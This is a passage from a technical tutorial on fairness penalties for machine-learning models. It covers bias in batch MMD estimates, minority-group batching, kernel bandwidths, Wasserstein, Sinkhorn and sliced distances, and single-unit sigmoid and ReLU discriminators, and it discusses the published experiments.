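For any kernel with $k(z,z)=1$, the V-statistic exceeds the true value on average by

$$\frac{1-\kappa_0}{n_0}+\frac{1-\kappa_1}{n_1}$$

where $\kappa_s$ is the expected similarity of two different people in group $s$. If we take $\kappa_s$ to be 0.35, the excess is about 0.32 with four people in each group and 0.0013 with a thousand. This is why *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020), which compares samples of equal size, can treat the choice of estimator as a minor matter. In a small batch the excess can be many times the quantity of interest.

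The excess affects training because $\kappa_s$ depends on the model, whereas a constant would have no gradient. The optimiser can lower the excess by giving people in the same group more similar scores, and it vanishes when those scores are identical. A biased penalty therefore pulls the model towards uninformative predictions even when the groups already match.

### Why the plain penalty overstates unfairness

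The same problem affects every IPM. Rychener and colleagues prove that the distance between two batches is, on average, at least as large as the distance between the distributions they were drawn from.

1. The penalty may be the distance itself or a convex, non-decreasing function of it, such as its square. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so it is enough to show that the distance is too large on average.
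2. On each batch, the IPM picks the discriminator that separates that particular batch best. Choosing again for every batch gives an average at least as high as keeping one discriminator throughout.
3. For a discriminator fixed in advance, the difference between the two batch averages is correct on average. The best fixed discriminator therefore gives the true distance, and the batch distance averages at least that much.

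When the groups have identical score distributions and the scores vary at all, the batch penalty is strictly greater than the true distance on average, because the true distance is zero but two random batches can differ by chance.

When scores in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared $L^2$ distance between the batches' distribution functions averages $\frac16(1/n_0+1/n_1)$. With four people in each group that is 0.083, over three times the 0.025 we found for the eight applicants, so their gap is no evidence of unfairness.

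### Batches with too few minority members

The U-statistic needs at least two people from each group because it divides by $n_s-1$. Suppose 5% of the records belong to the minority and the batch size is 32. The chance of drawing no minority member is $0.95^{32}=19\%$, and the chance of drawing exactly one is $32\times0.05\times0.95^{31}=33\%$. The penalty is therefore undefined in 52% of batches. This falls to 16% for batches of 64 and 1% for batches of 128.

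Rychener and colleagues solve this by letting the batch size vary. They keep drawing samples until the batch has reached its target size and contains at least two members of each group. In the 5% example with a target of 32, the average batch size is about 46.

Extending the batch fixes the penalty but biases the prediction loss, because an extended batch always ends on a member of the scarce group, so that group is over-represented. They correct for this by reweighting the prediction loss. In a batch that grew to $N$ people, the two scarce-group members each get weight $N/(2(N-1))$ and everyone else gets $N/(N-1)$. At $N=40$ those weights are 0.51 and 1.03. They give each group the share of the loss it would have had if drawing had stopped one person earlier.

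With both corrections, the gradient of the whole objective is unbiased when the penalty is a squared MMD, such as the energy distance. The standard convergence results for stochastic gradient descent assume an unbiased gradient. The proof does not cover $W_1$ or the unsquared MMD.

A fixed batch size also works if the group shares are known, although they write that batches of random size seem unavoidable for this purpose. The developer can leave the penalty out of any batch with fewer than two members of a group, and in the other batches divide it by the probability that a batch has at least two members of each group. In the 5% example that probability is 0.48, so skipping batches without the division amounts to training with about half the intended penalty weight.

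For a finite dataset, an easier fix is to give each group a fixed quota in every batch, as Rychener and colleagues do in most of their experiments. This means splitting the training data by group, shuffling each part, and filling every batch with a set number from each, in proportion to the groups' shares. With a 5% minority, the batch size must then be at least 40, with 38 people from one group and two from the other. The unbiased formula applies unchanged, and the prediction loss needs no correction.

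Two minority members are enough to remove the bias, but the estimate is still very noisy. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling*, derive the variance of the U-statistic for groups of different sizes. When the two distributions are equal, their formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat M_U)=c\left(\frac{2}{n_0(n_0-1)}+\frac{2}{n_1(n_1-1)}+\frac{4}{n_0n_1}\right)$$

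where $c$ depends on the kernel and the distribution. The bracket is 0.032 for a batch of 16 and 16, and 1.07 for a batch of 30 and two. The same 32 people give 33 times the variance when the split is that uneven.

Equal quotas are therefore attractive, but the prediction loss must then weight each group's average loss by its share of the population, or the model will be fitted to a population that is half minority. Equal quotas also repeat minority records more often. With a 5% minority, each minority record appears 19 times as often as each majority record, so the penalty may fit those few people closely and generalize poorly to new ones. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) links group imbalance to this poor generalization, in theory and in experiments, and tests balanced batches as a remedy.

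### What the bias does in training

Rychener and colleagues tested how the gradient's bias affects a regression on synthetic data. Each record had ten features, including the sensitive attribute, and the target was the largest of five random linear functions of the features. They redrew those functions every 2,000 records, so the model had to keep adapting. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units to minimize squared error plus the squared $L^2$ penalty, using either the biased or the unbiased gradient and a target batch size of 4 or 50. They ran each version five times and measured the loss on 1,000 new records.

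The biased version with batches of 4 stopped improving after about 500 records, at a relatively high loss. With batches of 50, it was still improving after 4,000 records, but it learned slowly because it had to collect 50 records before each update. The unbiased version with batches of 4 learned quickly and reached a low loss. Its batches needed two people from each group, which a random four include only 37.5% of the time, so the average batch size works out to 5.5. That difference is too small to explain the result.

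Their classification experiment used survey answers about drug use from 1,885 people. The task was to predict whether a respondent had ever used heroin, with race as the sensitive attribute. They trained a network with 16 hidden units on 1,413 records for 500 passes, tested it on the other 472, and repeated this ten times at each of several batch sizes. They measured unfairness by the Kolmogorov distance.

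| Training | Accuracy and unfairness on test data | Effect of batch size |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Accuracy of at least 80%, unfairness about 0.20 | Very little |
| Biased penalty | Much lower unfairness, slightly lower accuracy | Large |
| Unbiased penalty | Consistently high accuracy and low unfairness | Very little |

The run without a penalty is a control. Smaller batches also mean more updates per pass, which alone could have changed the results, but they made no visible difference without the penalty. However, the dataset is small, and a test set of 472 people gives only a rough estimate of a Kolmogorov distance.

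Evidence from larger models is mixed. *FairNVT* (2026), a method for image classifiers, also estimates group statistics within each batch. Smaller batches had little effect when the groups were split 57% to 43%. With a 77% to 23% split, they noticeably reduced accuracy while the fairness measures improved, probably because the predictions had moved closer to random guessing. A biased penalty would have the same effect, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tried batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 on seven datasets and found only small changes in fairness, whose direction varied by dataset. Batch size probably matters little for most models, but it deserves attention when the penalty is biased or one group is small.

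### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel determines which differences between the groups affect the penalty. For the eight applicants, the biased squared MMD is 0.38 at a bandwidth of 0.05, 0.034 at 0.2 and 0.009 at 1. With a very small bandwidth, each applicant has almost no similarity to anyone else, and the penalty has the same defect as total variation on raw samples. With a very large one, the squared MMD approaches the squared difference of means divided by the squared bandwidth, so it measures only the difference in averages.

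The usual starting point is the median heuristic, which Zhong and colleagues describe as a common choice. It sets the bandwidth to the median distance between all pairs of people, with both groups pooled. For the eight applicants, that gives 0.3. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses the root mean squared distance instead, which gives 0.35.

A rule of this kind matters much more in high dimensions. In the earlier example of two normal distributions in twenty dimensions, the MMD was only 0.0004 at a bandwidth of 1, even though the groups were easy to tell apart. The mean-distance rule sets the bandwidth to about 9.5, which raises the MMD to 0.36.

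With a fixed bandwidth, an encoder can lower the penalty simply by shrinking all its vectors, and the head can undo the shrinking by scaling them up again. Recomputing the bandwidth during training also prevents this, because the bandwidth shrinks with the distances between vectors. The energy distance has no bandwidth, so on a representation it needs some other control on scale, such as normalising the vectors.

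Using several bandwidths makes the choice of bandwidth less critical. Saillenfest and Lemberger, who remove gender and race from text representations with an MMD penalty, sum five Gaussian kernels with bandwidths of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 2 times the heuristic value. Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, also use a grid of bandwidths, so that the encoder can't leave group differences at a scale that a single kernel misses. The extra kernels add little computation because they all use the same pairwise distances. But the gain may be small, because Saillenfest and Lemberger got similar results with one kernel and only marginal improvement beyond two.

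### Sorting single scores

For single scores and groups of equal size, $W_1$ comes from pairing the sorted scores, as before. For groups of unequal size, we sort all the scores together. For each pair of adjacent scores, we find the fraction of each group at or below the lower score, then multiply the absolute difference between the two fractions by the distance to the higher score. $W_1$ is the sum of these products. Sorting $b$ scores takes time proportional to $b\log b$.

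The gradient of $W_1$ has a drawback near parity. In the example, it pushes the applicant at 0.2 towards a partner at 0.3 with a force of $1/n_0=0.25$, and the force would be the same if the partner were at 0.21. Updates can therefore overshoot and oscillate. Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026), in *OT-FairBoost*, penalise the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages the squared differences between partners. It is not an IPM, but it uses the same sort, and its gradient for a score $z$ with partner $T(z)$ is

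$$\frac{2}{n_0}\big(z-T(z)\big)$$

The force on the applicant at 0.2 is now 0.05, and it falls to 0.005 when the partner is at 0.21. Their models are decision trees, which give many people identical scores, so the partner of a tied score is ambiguous. They raise the tied score very slightly and use the partner it then has. Ties are rare in neural networks unless the scores saturate at 0 or 1.

The squared $L^2$ distance also needs only a sort, with the difference between the fractions squared before multiplying, but the resulting value is biased. The energy distance is twice this value. Subtracting $G_0/(n_0-1)+G_1/(n_1-1)$ from the energy distance removes its bias, where $G_s$ is the average absolute difference within group $s$, self-pairs included. For the eight applicants, this correction changes the energy distance from 0.05 to $-0.12$.

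MMD with a Gaussian kernel has no such shortcut, but the Laplace kernel $\exp(-|z-z'|/\tau)$ does. Zhong and colleagues describe a method due to Bodenham and Kawahara. In a sorted list, let $R_k$ be the total similarity of score $x_k$ to all the scores below it. Then

$$R_k=(R_{k-1}+1)\,e^{-(x_k-x_{k-1})/\tau}$$

because moving up the list multiplies every earlier similarity by the same factor. One pass over each group gives the within-group totals, and a pass over the pooled list gives the total for all pairs. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves the total between groups, with no approximation.

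### Many dimensions: Sinkhorn and slicing

Sorting fails for vectors, and the exact $W_1$ then needs a linear program at every step. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves a smoothed version. It looks for a transport plan $\gamma$, where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from person $i$ in group 0 to person $j$ in group 1, and it adds a penalty of strength $\varepsilon$ on plans that concentrate the mass on a few pairs. The best plan has the form

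$$\gamma_{ij}=a_i\,b_j\,e^{-\|z_i-w_j\|/\varepsilon}$$

The algorithm finds $a$ and $b$ by alternately rescaling the rows of this matrix so that each sums to $1/n_0$ and the columns so that each sums to $1/n_1$. This is still an inner loop, but it converges to a single best plan and doesn't require training a second network.

The smoothed cost is positive even between a group and itself. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half of each group's cost to itself. A small $\varepsilon$ brings the result close to the true Wasserstein distance but needs more rounds of rescaling. With a very large $\varepsilon$, the plan spreads everyone's mass evenly and the divergence becomes half the energy distance, which we could have computed directly. Between these extremes, the choice of $\varepsilon$ may not matter much. *RECAST* (2026), which uses Sinkhorn distances to reconstruct models,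 varied the smoothing from 0.2 to 0.005 on the Adult data and found that the predicted labels hardly changed. It did not use the distance as a fairness penalty, so trying a few values is still worthwhile.

The sliced Wasserstein distance projects every vector onto a random direction, computes $W_1$ between the two sets of projections by sorting, and averages the results over many directions. *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients* (2025) uses this penalty to train a fair encoder with a two-dimensional representation.

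Slicing can detect differences that comparing each coordinate separately misses. In the earlier example, group 0 was split between (0,0) and (1,1), and group 1 between (0,1) and (1,0). On the diagonal, group 0 projects to 0 and 1.41 while all of group 1 projects to 0.71, so $W_1$ along that direction is 0.71. The average over all directions is 0.37, compared with a true $W_1$ of 1.

The sliced distance never exceeds the true one, and it shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, because most random directions are nearly at right angles to any given difference. If the groups differ only by a shift of length 1, the sliced distance is 0.64 in two dimensions and about 0.10 in 64. A penalty weight tuned for one representation will therefore be wrong for one with more dimensions.

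### Cost per step

In the table, $b$ is the batch size, $d$ the number of coordinates in the representation, $M$ the number of bandwidths, $L$ the number of random directions and $T$ the number of Sinkhorn rounds.

| Penalty | Cost for single scores | Cost for vectors | Unbiased estimate from a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference of means | $b$ | $bd$ | Yes |
| $W_1$, exact | $b\log b$ | Linear program with about $b^2/2$ constraints | No |
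| Sinkhorn divergence | Unnecessary; sort instead | $b^2(d+T)$ | No |
| Sliced $W_1$ | Same as $W_1$ | $Lb(d+\log b)$ | No |
| Energy distance | $b\log b$ | $b^2d$ | Yes |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernels | $b^2M$ | $b^2(d+M)$ | Yes |
| Squared MMD, Laplace kernel | $b\log b$ | $b^2d$ | Yes |

The quadratic terms take little computation in small batches. For 128 people and 64 coordinates, the pairwise distances take about a million multiplications, roughly as many as passing the batch through two layers of 64 units. Memory becomes the limit with very large batches, because the program has to store a number for every pair. A batch of 8,192 has about 67 million pairs, so one matrix in single precision takes about 270 megabytes. Saillenfest and Lemberger used batches of at least that size to remove gender, but found that batches of 512 still worked well.

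If a large batch is unavoidable, the developer can compare only some of the pairs. *Kernel Quantile Embeddings and Associated Probability Metrics* (2025) lists MMD estimators whose computation time grows linearly with $b$, but their estimates are noisier. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) studies random Fourier features, which replace the kernel with a fixed number of random cosine functions. The developer then compares each function's average between the groups. This also takes time linear in $b$, but a finite set of averages can agree while the distributions differ, so the developer should redraw the functions during training.

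## Very small discriminators: the sigmoid and ReLU metrics

Random Fourier features compare the groups on randomly drawn functions. Another option is to search for the function that best separates the groups among those that a single neural network unit can compute. This option falls between a closed form, which needs no search, and a full adversary. The search is much smaller than training a network, but it runs at every training step.

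### One unit in place of a network

Kim and colleagues use sigmoid units as discriminators:

$$\mathcal V_{\text{sig}}=\{\,\sigma(\theta\cdot z+\mu)\;:\;\theta\in\mathbb R^m,\ \mu\in\mathbb R\,\},\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The vector $\theta$ has one weight for each of the $m$ coordinates of the representation, and $\mu$ is an offset. The representation has 60 coordinates on the Adult data, so the discriminator has 61 parameters. An adversary with one hidden layer of 100 units would have 6,201.

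The sigmoid metric is very close to the adversarial training of Madras and colleagues. Without hidden layers, their adversary is a sigmoid of a weighted sum, and the largest value of its loss is the sigmoid metric.

Park and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$\mathcal V_{\text{ReLU}}=\{\,\max(\theta\cdot z+\mu,\,0)\;:\;\|\theta\|=1,\ -1\le\mu\le 1\,\}$$

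They assume that every representation vector has length at most 1. The parameter count is the same, although fixing the length of $\theta$ removes one degree of freedom.

For single scores, the sigmoid metric equals the Kolmogorov distance. A rising sigmoid is an average of step functions at different thresholds, so its gap between the groups is an average of parity gaps and cannot exceed the largest one. With large enough weights, a sigmoid can also get arbitrarily close to any single step. By the same argument, the sigmoid metric for vectors is the largest parity gap of any rule that approves people when a weighted sum of their coordinates passes a threshold.

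The ReLU metric also depends on how far apart the scores are. At the bank where everyone in group 0 scores 0.55, while half of group 1 scores 0.9 and half 0.2, the sigmoid metric is 0.5, the parity gap at a threshold of 0.55. The best ReLU stays at zero up to 0.55 and then rises, so its average is 0 in group 0 and $0.5\times0.35=0.175$ in group 1. The ReLU metric is the difference, 0.175, which is half the Wasserstein distance.

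A single unit can miss differences between groups that a larger network could detect. In the example where group 0 is split between (0,0) and (1,1), and group 1 between (0,1) and (1,0), a straight line can cut off one corner but can't put the two groups on opposite sides. The sigmoid metric is 0.5, yet a head that approves people whose coordinates are equal has a parity gap of 1. Both papers prove that a small value of their metric limits the unfairness of sufficiently smooth heads, with constants that depend on the class of heads.

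### Why zero still means identical distributions

With linear functions, the distance is zero whenever the group means agree. The sigmoid and ReLU classes, though small, avoid this weakness because the search includes the point where the unit bends or steps. The proofs for the two metrics have the same outline.

1. Suppose the metric is zero, so that every unit has the same average in both groups. Pick any direction $a$ and threshold $t$.
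2. Build a step at $t$ from the allowed units. For sigmoids, take $\sigma((a\cdot z-t)/\delta)$ and let $\delta$ shrink towards zero. For ReLUs, subtract two units whose offsets differ by $\delta$ and divide by $\delta$. The result is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance $\delta$, and it also becomes a step as $\delta$ shrinks.
3. The average of this step is the share of a group with $a\cdot z$ above $t$. The shares are therefore equal in both groups for every $t$, which means that $a\cdot Z$ has the same distribution in both.
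4. This holds in every direction. The distributions of all the one-dimensional projections together determine the distribution of a vector, so the groups' representations have the same distribution.

The second step needs the offset. Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh (2021), in *Separation Results between Fixed-Kernel and Feature-Learning Probability Metrics*, proved that ReLU units without an offset can give a distance of zero between different distributions on a sphere. For example, suppose group 0 occupies three alternate corners of a regular hexagon, each at distance 1 from the origin at its centre, and group 1 occupies the other three. If $\theta$ points at one of group 0's corners, the unit returns 1, 0 and 0 in group 0 and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in group 1, so the averages are equal, as they are in every other direction. With the same $\theta$ and an offset of $-0.5$, the averages become 0.17 and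 0. A developer who normalises the representation to length 1 should therefore check that the discriminator still has its offset.

This proof does not cover a random search over finitely many units, so a computed value of zero shows only that the search found no unit that separates the groups.

### What a wider network would add

Paik, Celentano and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed almost the same distance as the ReLU metric, with a slightly different range of offsets, in *Integral Probability Metrics Meet Neural Networks*. They used it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, and proved that a single unit attains the maximum over all networks with one hidden layer of any width and total weight at most 1.

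The reason is short. Write $\Delta(v)$ for the difference between the two groups' averages of $v$. A network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of units, $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where each $v_j$ has a weight vector of length 1. Then

$$\Big|\Delta\Big(\sum_j a_j v_j\Big)\Big|\;\le\;\sum_j |a_j|\,|\Delta(v_j)|\;\le\;\max_j|\Delta(v_j)|\qquad\text{when }\sum_j|a_j|\le 1$$

so putting all the weight on the best unit is at least as good as spreading it. A wide adversary without this limit can still build sharper functions, such as the one that approves people with equal coordinates.

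Taking the maximum over directions avoids the dilution that shrinks the sliced Wasserstein distance in high dimensions. If the groups differ only by a shift of length 0.5, the ReLU metric is 0.5 in any number of dimensions, because a unit pointing along the shift measures its full length.

The same dilution can occur with MMD. Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh compared the largest difference over all units with an MMD that averages the squared differences over the same units. They constructed pairs of distributions for which the ratio of the first distance to the second grows exponentially with the dimension, and one pair in 20 dimensions has a ratio of 93. They chose these pairs to bring out the contrast, so the ratio may be much smaller for real groups.

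### Searching for the best unit

Both metrics pose a nonconvex problem, in which gradient ascent can stop at a unit that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Park and colleagues deal with this by running many searches at once:

1. Draw $K$ units with random weights and offsets.
2. For each unit, compute the difference between its average outputs in the two groups. Square the differences and add them up.
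3. Take one gradient step that raises the sum. Each unit appears in only one term, so this is the same as $K$ separate searches. Squaring means that a unit can improve whichever group has the higher average.
4. Rescale every weight vector to length 1, leaving the offsets alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the largest absolute difference among the $K$ units.

Without the rescaling, larger weights could increase a unit's difference indefinitely. The offset needs no rescaling because, for all vectors of length at most 1, any offset above 1 makes the unit linear and any offset below $-1$ makes it zero. A unit that is zero for the whole batch also has a zero gradient, so gradient steps cannot change it. This is another reason to use many starting points.

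Their fairness experiments use $K=100$, so for a 60-dimensional representation the search updates 6,100 numbers to find a small discriminator. This is almost as many as the 6,201 parameters in the adversary with 100 hidden units.

Paik and colleagues search with a network of ten units instead of one, because they found that the extra units make the optimisation more stable. They run 200 gradient steps from each of three random starts and keep the best value, but cannot guarantee that it is the maximum. Missing the maximum matters less for their test than for a penalty. They compare the result with values from the same search on randomly shuffled groups, so a weak search makes the test less sensitive without producing extra false alarms. With a penalty, a weak search during training understates the difference between the groups.

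Kim and colleagues use a single sigmoid unit and keep it from batch to batch. For each batch of 512 people, they take two ascent steps on the unit and then one descent step on the encoder and the head or decoder. The logged penalty is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum, as with a larger adversary.

Stopping the maximization early can help with the sigmoid metric, because a gentle sigmoid can give the model a useful gradient when the steep one that attains the maximum does not. For the scores of the eight applicants from earlier, the maximum is the Kolmogorov distance, which stays at 0.25 when group 1's scores fall by 0.09. With a gentler sigmoid, which has a weight of 10 and its midpoint at 0.5, the same shift reduces the gap from 0.12 to 0.012.

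The true maximum would also be useless on a small batch. In 60 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any 61 vectors into any two groups, unless the vectors lie in a smaller subspace. The sigmoid metric on such a batch is therefore 1 even if both groups come from the same distribution. Large batches and few ascent steps keep the penalty away from 1, but the penalty then depends on the training settings as well as on the groups.

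If the encoder halves every vector, the ReLU metric halves, so it needs the same control on scale as the energy distance. The sigmoid metric does not change, because doubling the discriminator's weights offsets the smaller vectors.

### Results for the sigmoid metric in 2022

Louizos and colleagues put an MMD penalty on a fair representation in 2015, and MMD is an IPM. The claim by Kim and colleagues, in the introduction to their 2022 paper, that the IPM "has not been used for fair representation" is therefore wrong as stated. They acknowledge in the appendix that the earlier penalty is "also a kind of IPM". Their new contributions were the single-unit discriminator and the guarantees that came with it.

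The experiments compared the sigmoid metric mainly with the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, then four years old. They used three datasets:

- Adult, the US census data from earlier, again with gender as the sensitive attribute. The task was to predict an income above $50,000.
- COMPAS, with criminal records of over 5,000 people in Florida. The task was to predict reoffending within two years, with race as the sensitive attribute.
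- Health, with the insurance claims of over 60,000 patients. The task was to predict an index of ten-year mortality risk, with age above or below 70 as the sensitive attribute. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) later extended IPM penalties to attributes like age without such a cut.

The encoder had a single layer, with 60 outputs for Adult, 8 for COMPAS and 40 for Health. In the supervised version, Kim and colleagues trained the encoder and head together. In the unsupervised version, they trained the encoder with a decoder that reconstructed the records, froze the encoder, and then trained five kinds of head on the representation: a linear model, a support vector machine and three small neural networks. They ran the baselines themselves, averaged results over five runs, and varied the penalty weight to trace accuracy against the parity gap.

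The sigmoid metric gave a better trade-off than the adversarial baseline in the supervised version. It was also competitive with two methods that penalise the predictions directly and learn no separate representation. In the unsupervised version, its clearest advantage was on COMPAS, where it did better by a wide margin with all five heads. It also had the better trade-off in a further test on Adult, which used artificial labels generated from a random direction in a representation trained without a fairness penalty.

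The most useful results come from tasks the encoder was not trained for. Kim and colleagues trained a separate support vector machine for each of five medical conditions labeled in the Health data. They also tested two newer datasets, using a small neural network as the head. ACSIncome is a census dataset designed to replace Adult, and Toxicity consists of online comments that the language model BERT had converted to vectors. Each cell gives accuracy, then the parity gap.

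| Task | No fairness penalty | Adversarial baseline | Sigmoid metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health: MSC2A3 | 66.5%, 0.110 | 64.2%, 0.103 | 64.6%, 0.055 |
| Health: METAB3 | 66.9%, 0.093 | 66.2%, 0.091 | 66.4%, 0.084 |
| Health: ARTHSPIN | 69.5%, 0.062 | 69.0%, 0.047 | 69.2%, 0.036 |
| Health: NEUMENT | 75.9%, 0.302 | 73.0%, 0.170 | 72.8%, 0.138 |
| Health: RESPR4 | 73.0%, 0.011 | 72.7%, 0.009 | 72.7%, 0.003 |
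| ACSIncome | 71.6%, 0.135 | 69.4%, 0.027 | 69.5%, 0.017 |
| Toxicity | 80.2%, 0.042 | 79.0%, 0.021 | 79.0%, 0.013 |

The sigmoid metric has the smaller gap in every row, at nearly the same accuracy. It roughly halves the gap on MSC2A3, from 0.103 to 0.055, and reduces it by 0.032 on NEUMENT. The other improvements are 0.011 or less. The table has no error bars, and a single parity gap measured on the 14,287 test patients can have a standard error of about 0.008 even with groups of equal size. Testing both methods on the same patients cancels some of that noise, but the improvements on METAB3 and RESPR4 are small enough to be weak evidence individually.

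The adversarial baseline may also have been weak. On MSC2A3 it lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy and reduced the gap by only 0.007. The paper also reports that the baseline's results vary a lot with the optimiser and learning rate, so some of the single unit's advantage may come from easier tuning. Easier tuning is useful in practice, but it would not show that a single unit is a better discriminator than a well-trained network.

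Kim and colleagues also compared their method with the variational fair autoencoder on Adult and found the sigmoid metric more stable and more accurate at a given gap. They call computational simplicity an "obvious practical advantage" of their method. The autoencoder as a whole is more complicated to train, but its MMD penalty has a closed form and the sigmoid metric does not. Testing both penalties on the same encoder would have been more informative.

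### Results for the ReLU metric

Park and colleagues ran that kind of test in 2025, changing the penalty and keeping the rest of the model. They used three datasets: Adult, a Dutch census dataset, and Crime, which covers about 2,000 US communities. On the Dutch data, the model predicted whether a person had a high-level occupation, and the sensitive attribute was gender. On Crime, it predicted whether a community had a high crime rate, and the sensitive attribute was whether the community's share of Black residents was high or low.

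The encoder had two layers, and the head was a linear model or a network with 100 hidden units, either ReLU or sigmoid. Training ran for 200 passes through the data, with two ascent steps per encoder update. The results are averages over five random splits. The baselines were the sigmoid metric (also with 100 random starts), an adversary with 100 hidden units, a network approximating the Hölder metric, and Deka and Sutherland's MMD-based method.

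The ReLU metric performed about as well as the best baselines on Adult and the Dutch data. It did better on Crime, though Park and colleagues say that the margins were "not large". They report the fairness results only as curves. The Crime test sets had 200 communities each, and at that size a parity gap can have a standard error of about 0.07. Averaging over five splits reduces the error, but a small margin on this dataset is still weak evidence. The paper also describes an 80:20 split, but its listed sample sizes match that ratio only for the Dutch data.

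The MMD-based baseline, from Deka and Sutherland, could not reduce the gap below a certain level. But its loss is built from the power of a statistical test, so a plain squared MMD penalty might not have the same limit. According to Park and colleagues, the adversarial baseline measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence. That corresponds to an adversary trained with cross-entropy, not with the group-averaged loss that Madras and colleagues recommended.

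The only numbers that compare the sigmoid, ReLU and MMD penalties come from a different application, estimating the effect of a treatment. Park and colleagues reweighted untreated people until their characteristics matched those of treated people, using each distance to measure the match. In 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each, the typical error of the estimate was 2.1 with the ReLU metric and 3.0 with either the sigmoid metric or a Gaussian MMD. The MMD used one fixed bandwidth, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference.

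The two papers share three authors, and all the fairness results above come from the people who designed the metrics. They measured the parity gaps of heads trained for ordinary tasks, but did not train a new attacker to recover the sensitive attribute from the frozen representation. They also did not test the energy distance. A developer whose energy-distance or MMD penalty already works has little reason to switch based on these experiments.

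## Where to put the penalty and how to weight it

The developer also has to decide where in the model to apply the distance. A penalty on the representation is meant to cover heads trained later. A penalty on the final score covers only one model, but the score is one-dimensional, so the distance is easier to estimate and can often be computed by sorting.

### Representation or score

Suppose a bank's encoder outputs two numbers. One summarises repayment history and has the same distribution in both groups, and the other is $S$. The bank's own head ignores the second number, so its scores have the same distribution in both groups and a penalty on them is zero. But a vendor who trains a new head on the same vectors can read everyone's group from the second number and produce a parity gap of 1. Only a penalty on the representation would have detected this problem.

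If the vendor receives just the score, however, matching the scores is enough. The choice therefore depends mostly on what the developer hands over.

In principle, a penalty on the representation need not make predictions of the training label any worse than a penalty on the score would, since a flexible encoder could output the fair score as its representation. In practice, some difference between the groups' representations usually remains, and a steep prediction head can magnify it, so the difference in scores is worth measuring even when the penalty is on the representation.

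*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* compares an MMD penalty on a 50-dimensional representation with two penalties on the predictions. On the Adult and Crime data, the representation penalty gave better accuracy at a given level of fairness on test data, even though an output penalty had the lower loss on training data. Overfitting probably explains this, with the representation penalty acting as a regulariser. On two datasets from the Slovak social network Pokec, the methods performed about equally. These results are weak evidence about placement because the paper did not test the same MMD in both places. One output penalty compared only average predictions, and the other used a maximal correlation.

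A developer can also penalise both. Park and Lim (2025), in *FnRGNN*, do this for a graph neural network, which predicts a number for each person from that person's record and those of their contacts. Their loss is

$$\text{squared error}+\lambda_1\,\text{MMD}^2(\text{representations})+\lambda_2\,(\text{Sinkhorn}+\text{moments})(\text{predictions})$$

where the moments term is the difference between the groups' means plus the difference between their variances. They also reduce the influence of contacts from the other group, and compute the penalties on 500 sampled people per group. (The predictions are single numbers, so a sort would have done instead of Sinkhorn.)

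On one Pokec dataset, with region as the sensitive attribute, Park and Lim's model had a squared error of 0.062 and a mean gap of 0.017. An earlier method that aligns only the representations had a lower error, 0.034, but a larger mean gap, 0.075. Matching only the average predictions can leave the variances far apart, which is a known weakness. A network that did this had the smallest mean gap, 0.008, but by far the largest variance gap, 0.107, compared with 0.005 for Park and Lim's model.

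### Training with labels or on reconstruction

A representation penalty needs a second loss that makes the encoder keep useful information. If the developer has labels, the prediction loss does this, and the encoder keeps the information that helps predict those labels. The representation may then contain little that a head for a different task can use.

Without labels, a decoder that reconstructs the record does the same job. The variational fair autoencoder of 2015 gives the decoder $S$ as well as $Z$, so $Z$ doesn't have to contain $S$. The encoder can still store $S$ in $Z$, so Louizos and colleagues added the MMD penalty. When labels are available, they use a second layer of hidden variables to bring label information into $Z$, because removing $S$ can otherwise remove much of that information if the label and $S$ are correlated.

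In *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning*, Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020) train one inner layer on several labelled tasks at once and constrain the MMD or Sinkhorn divergence between the groups at that layer. They also derive bounds on how well the shared representation transfers to new tasks. This design makes sense for a bank that already has labels for, say, default, late payment and early repayment, and expects to add related tasks later.

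Reconstruction doesn't require such an assumption about the later tasks, but it uses capacity on columns that no task will need. The penalty weight doesn't carry over between the two settings. A reconstruction loss that sums errors over 100 columns can be far larger than the loss on one label, so the same $\lambda$ would have much less effect.

### When a regression needs no penalty

For a regression model that makes its own predictions, the developer may not need a penalty. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, train an ordinary model and then adjust its predictions until the Wasserstein distance between any two groups is at most a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. With squared loss and two groups, the best adjustment has a formula.

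Let $Q_s^*(u)$ be the original prediction at rank $u$ in group $s$, so that $Q_s^*(0.5)$ is the group's median, and let $r_s$ be the group's share of the population. Write $\bar Q^*=r_0Q_0^*+r_1Q_1^*$ for the weighted average of the two curves and $\Delta^*=Q_1^*-Q_0^*$ for the gap between them. If the original model is the best possible one, replacing its curves with $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ raises the mean squared error by

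$$r_0\|Q_0^*-Q_0\|^2+r_1\|Q_1^*-Q_1\|^2=\|\bar Q^*-\bar Q\|^2+r_0r_1\|\Delta^*-\Delta\|^2$$

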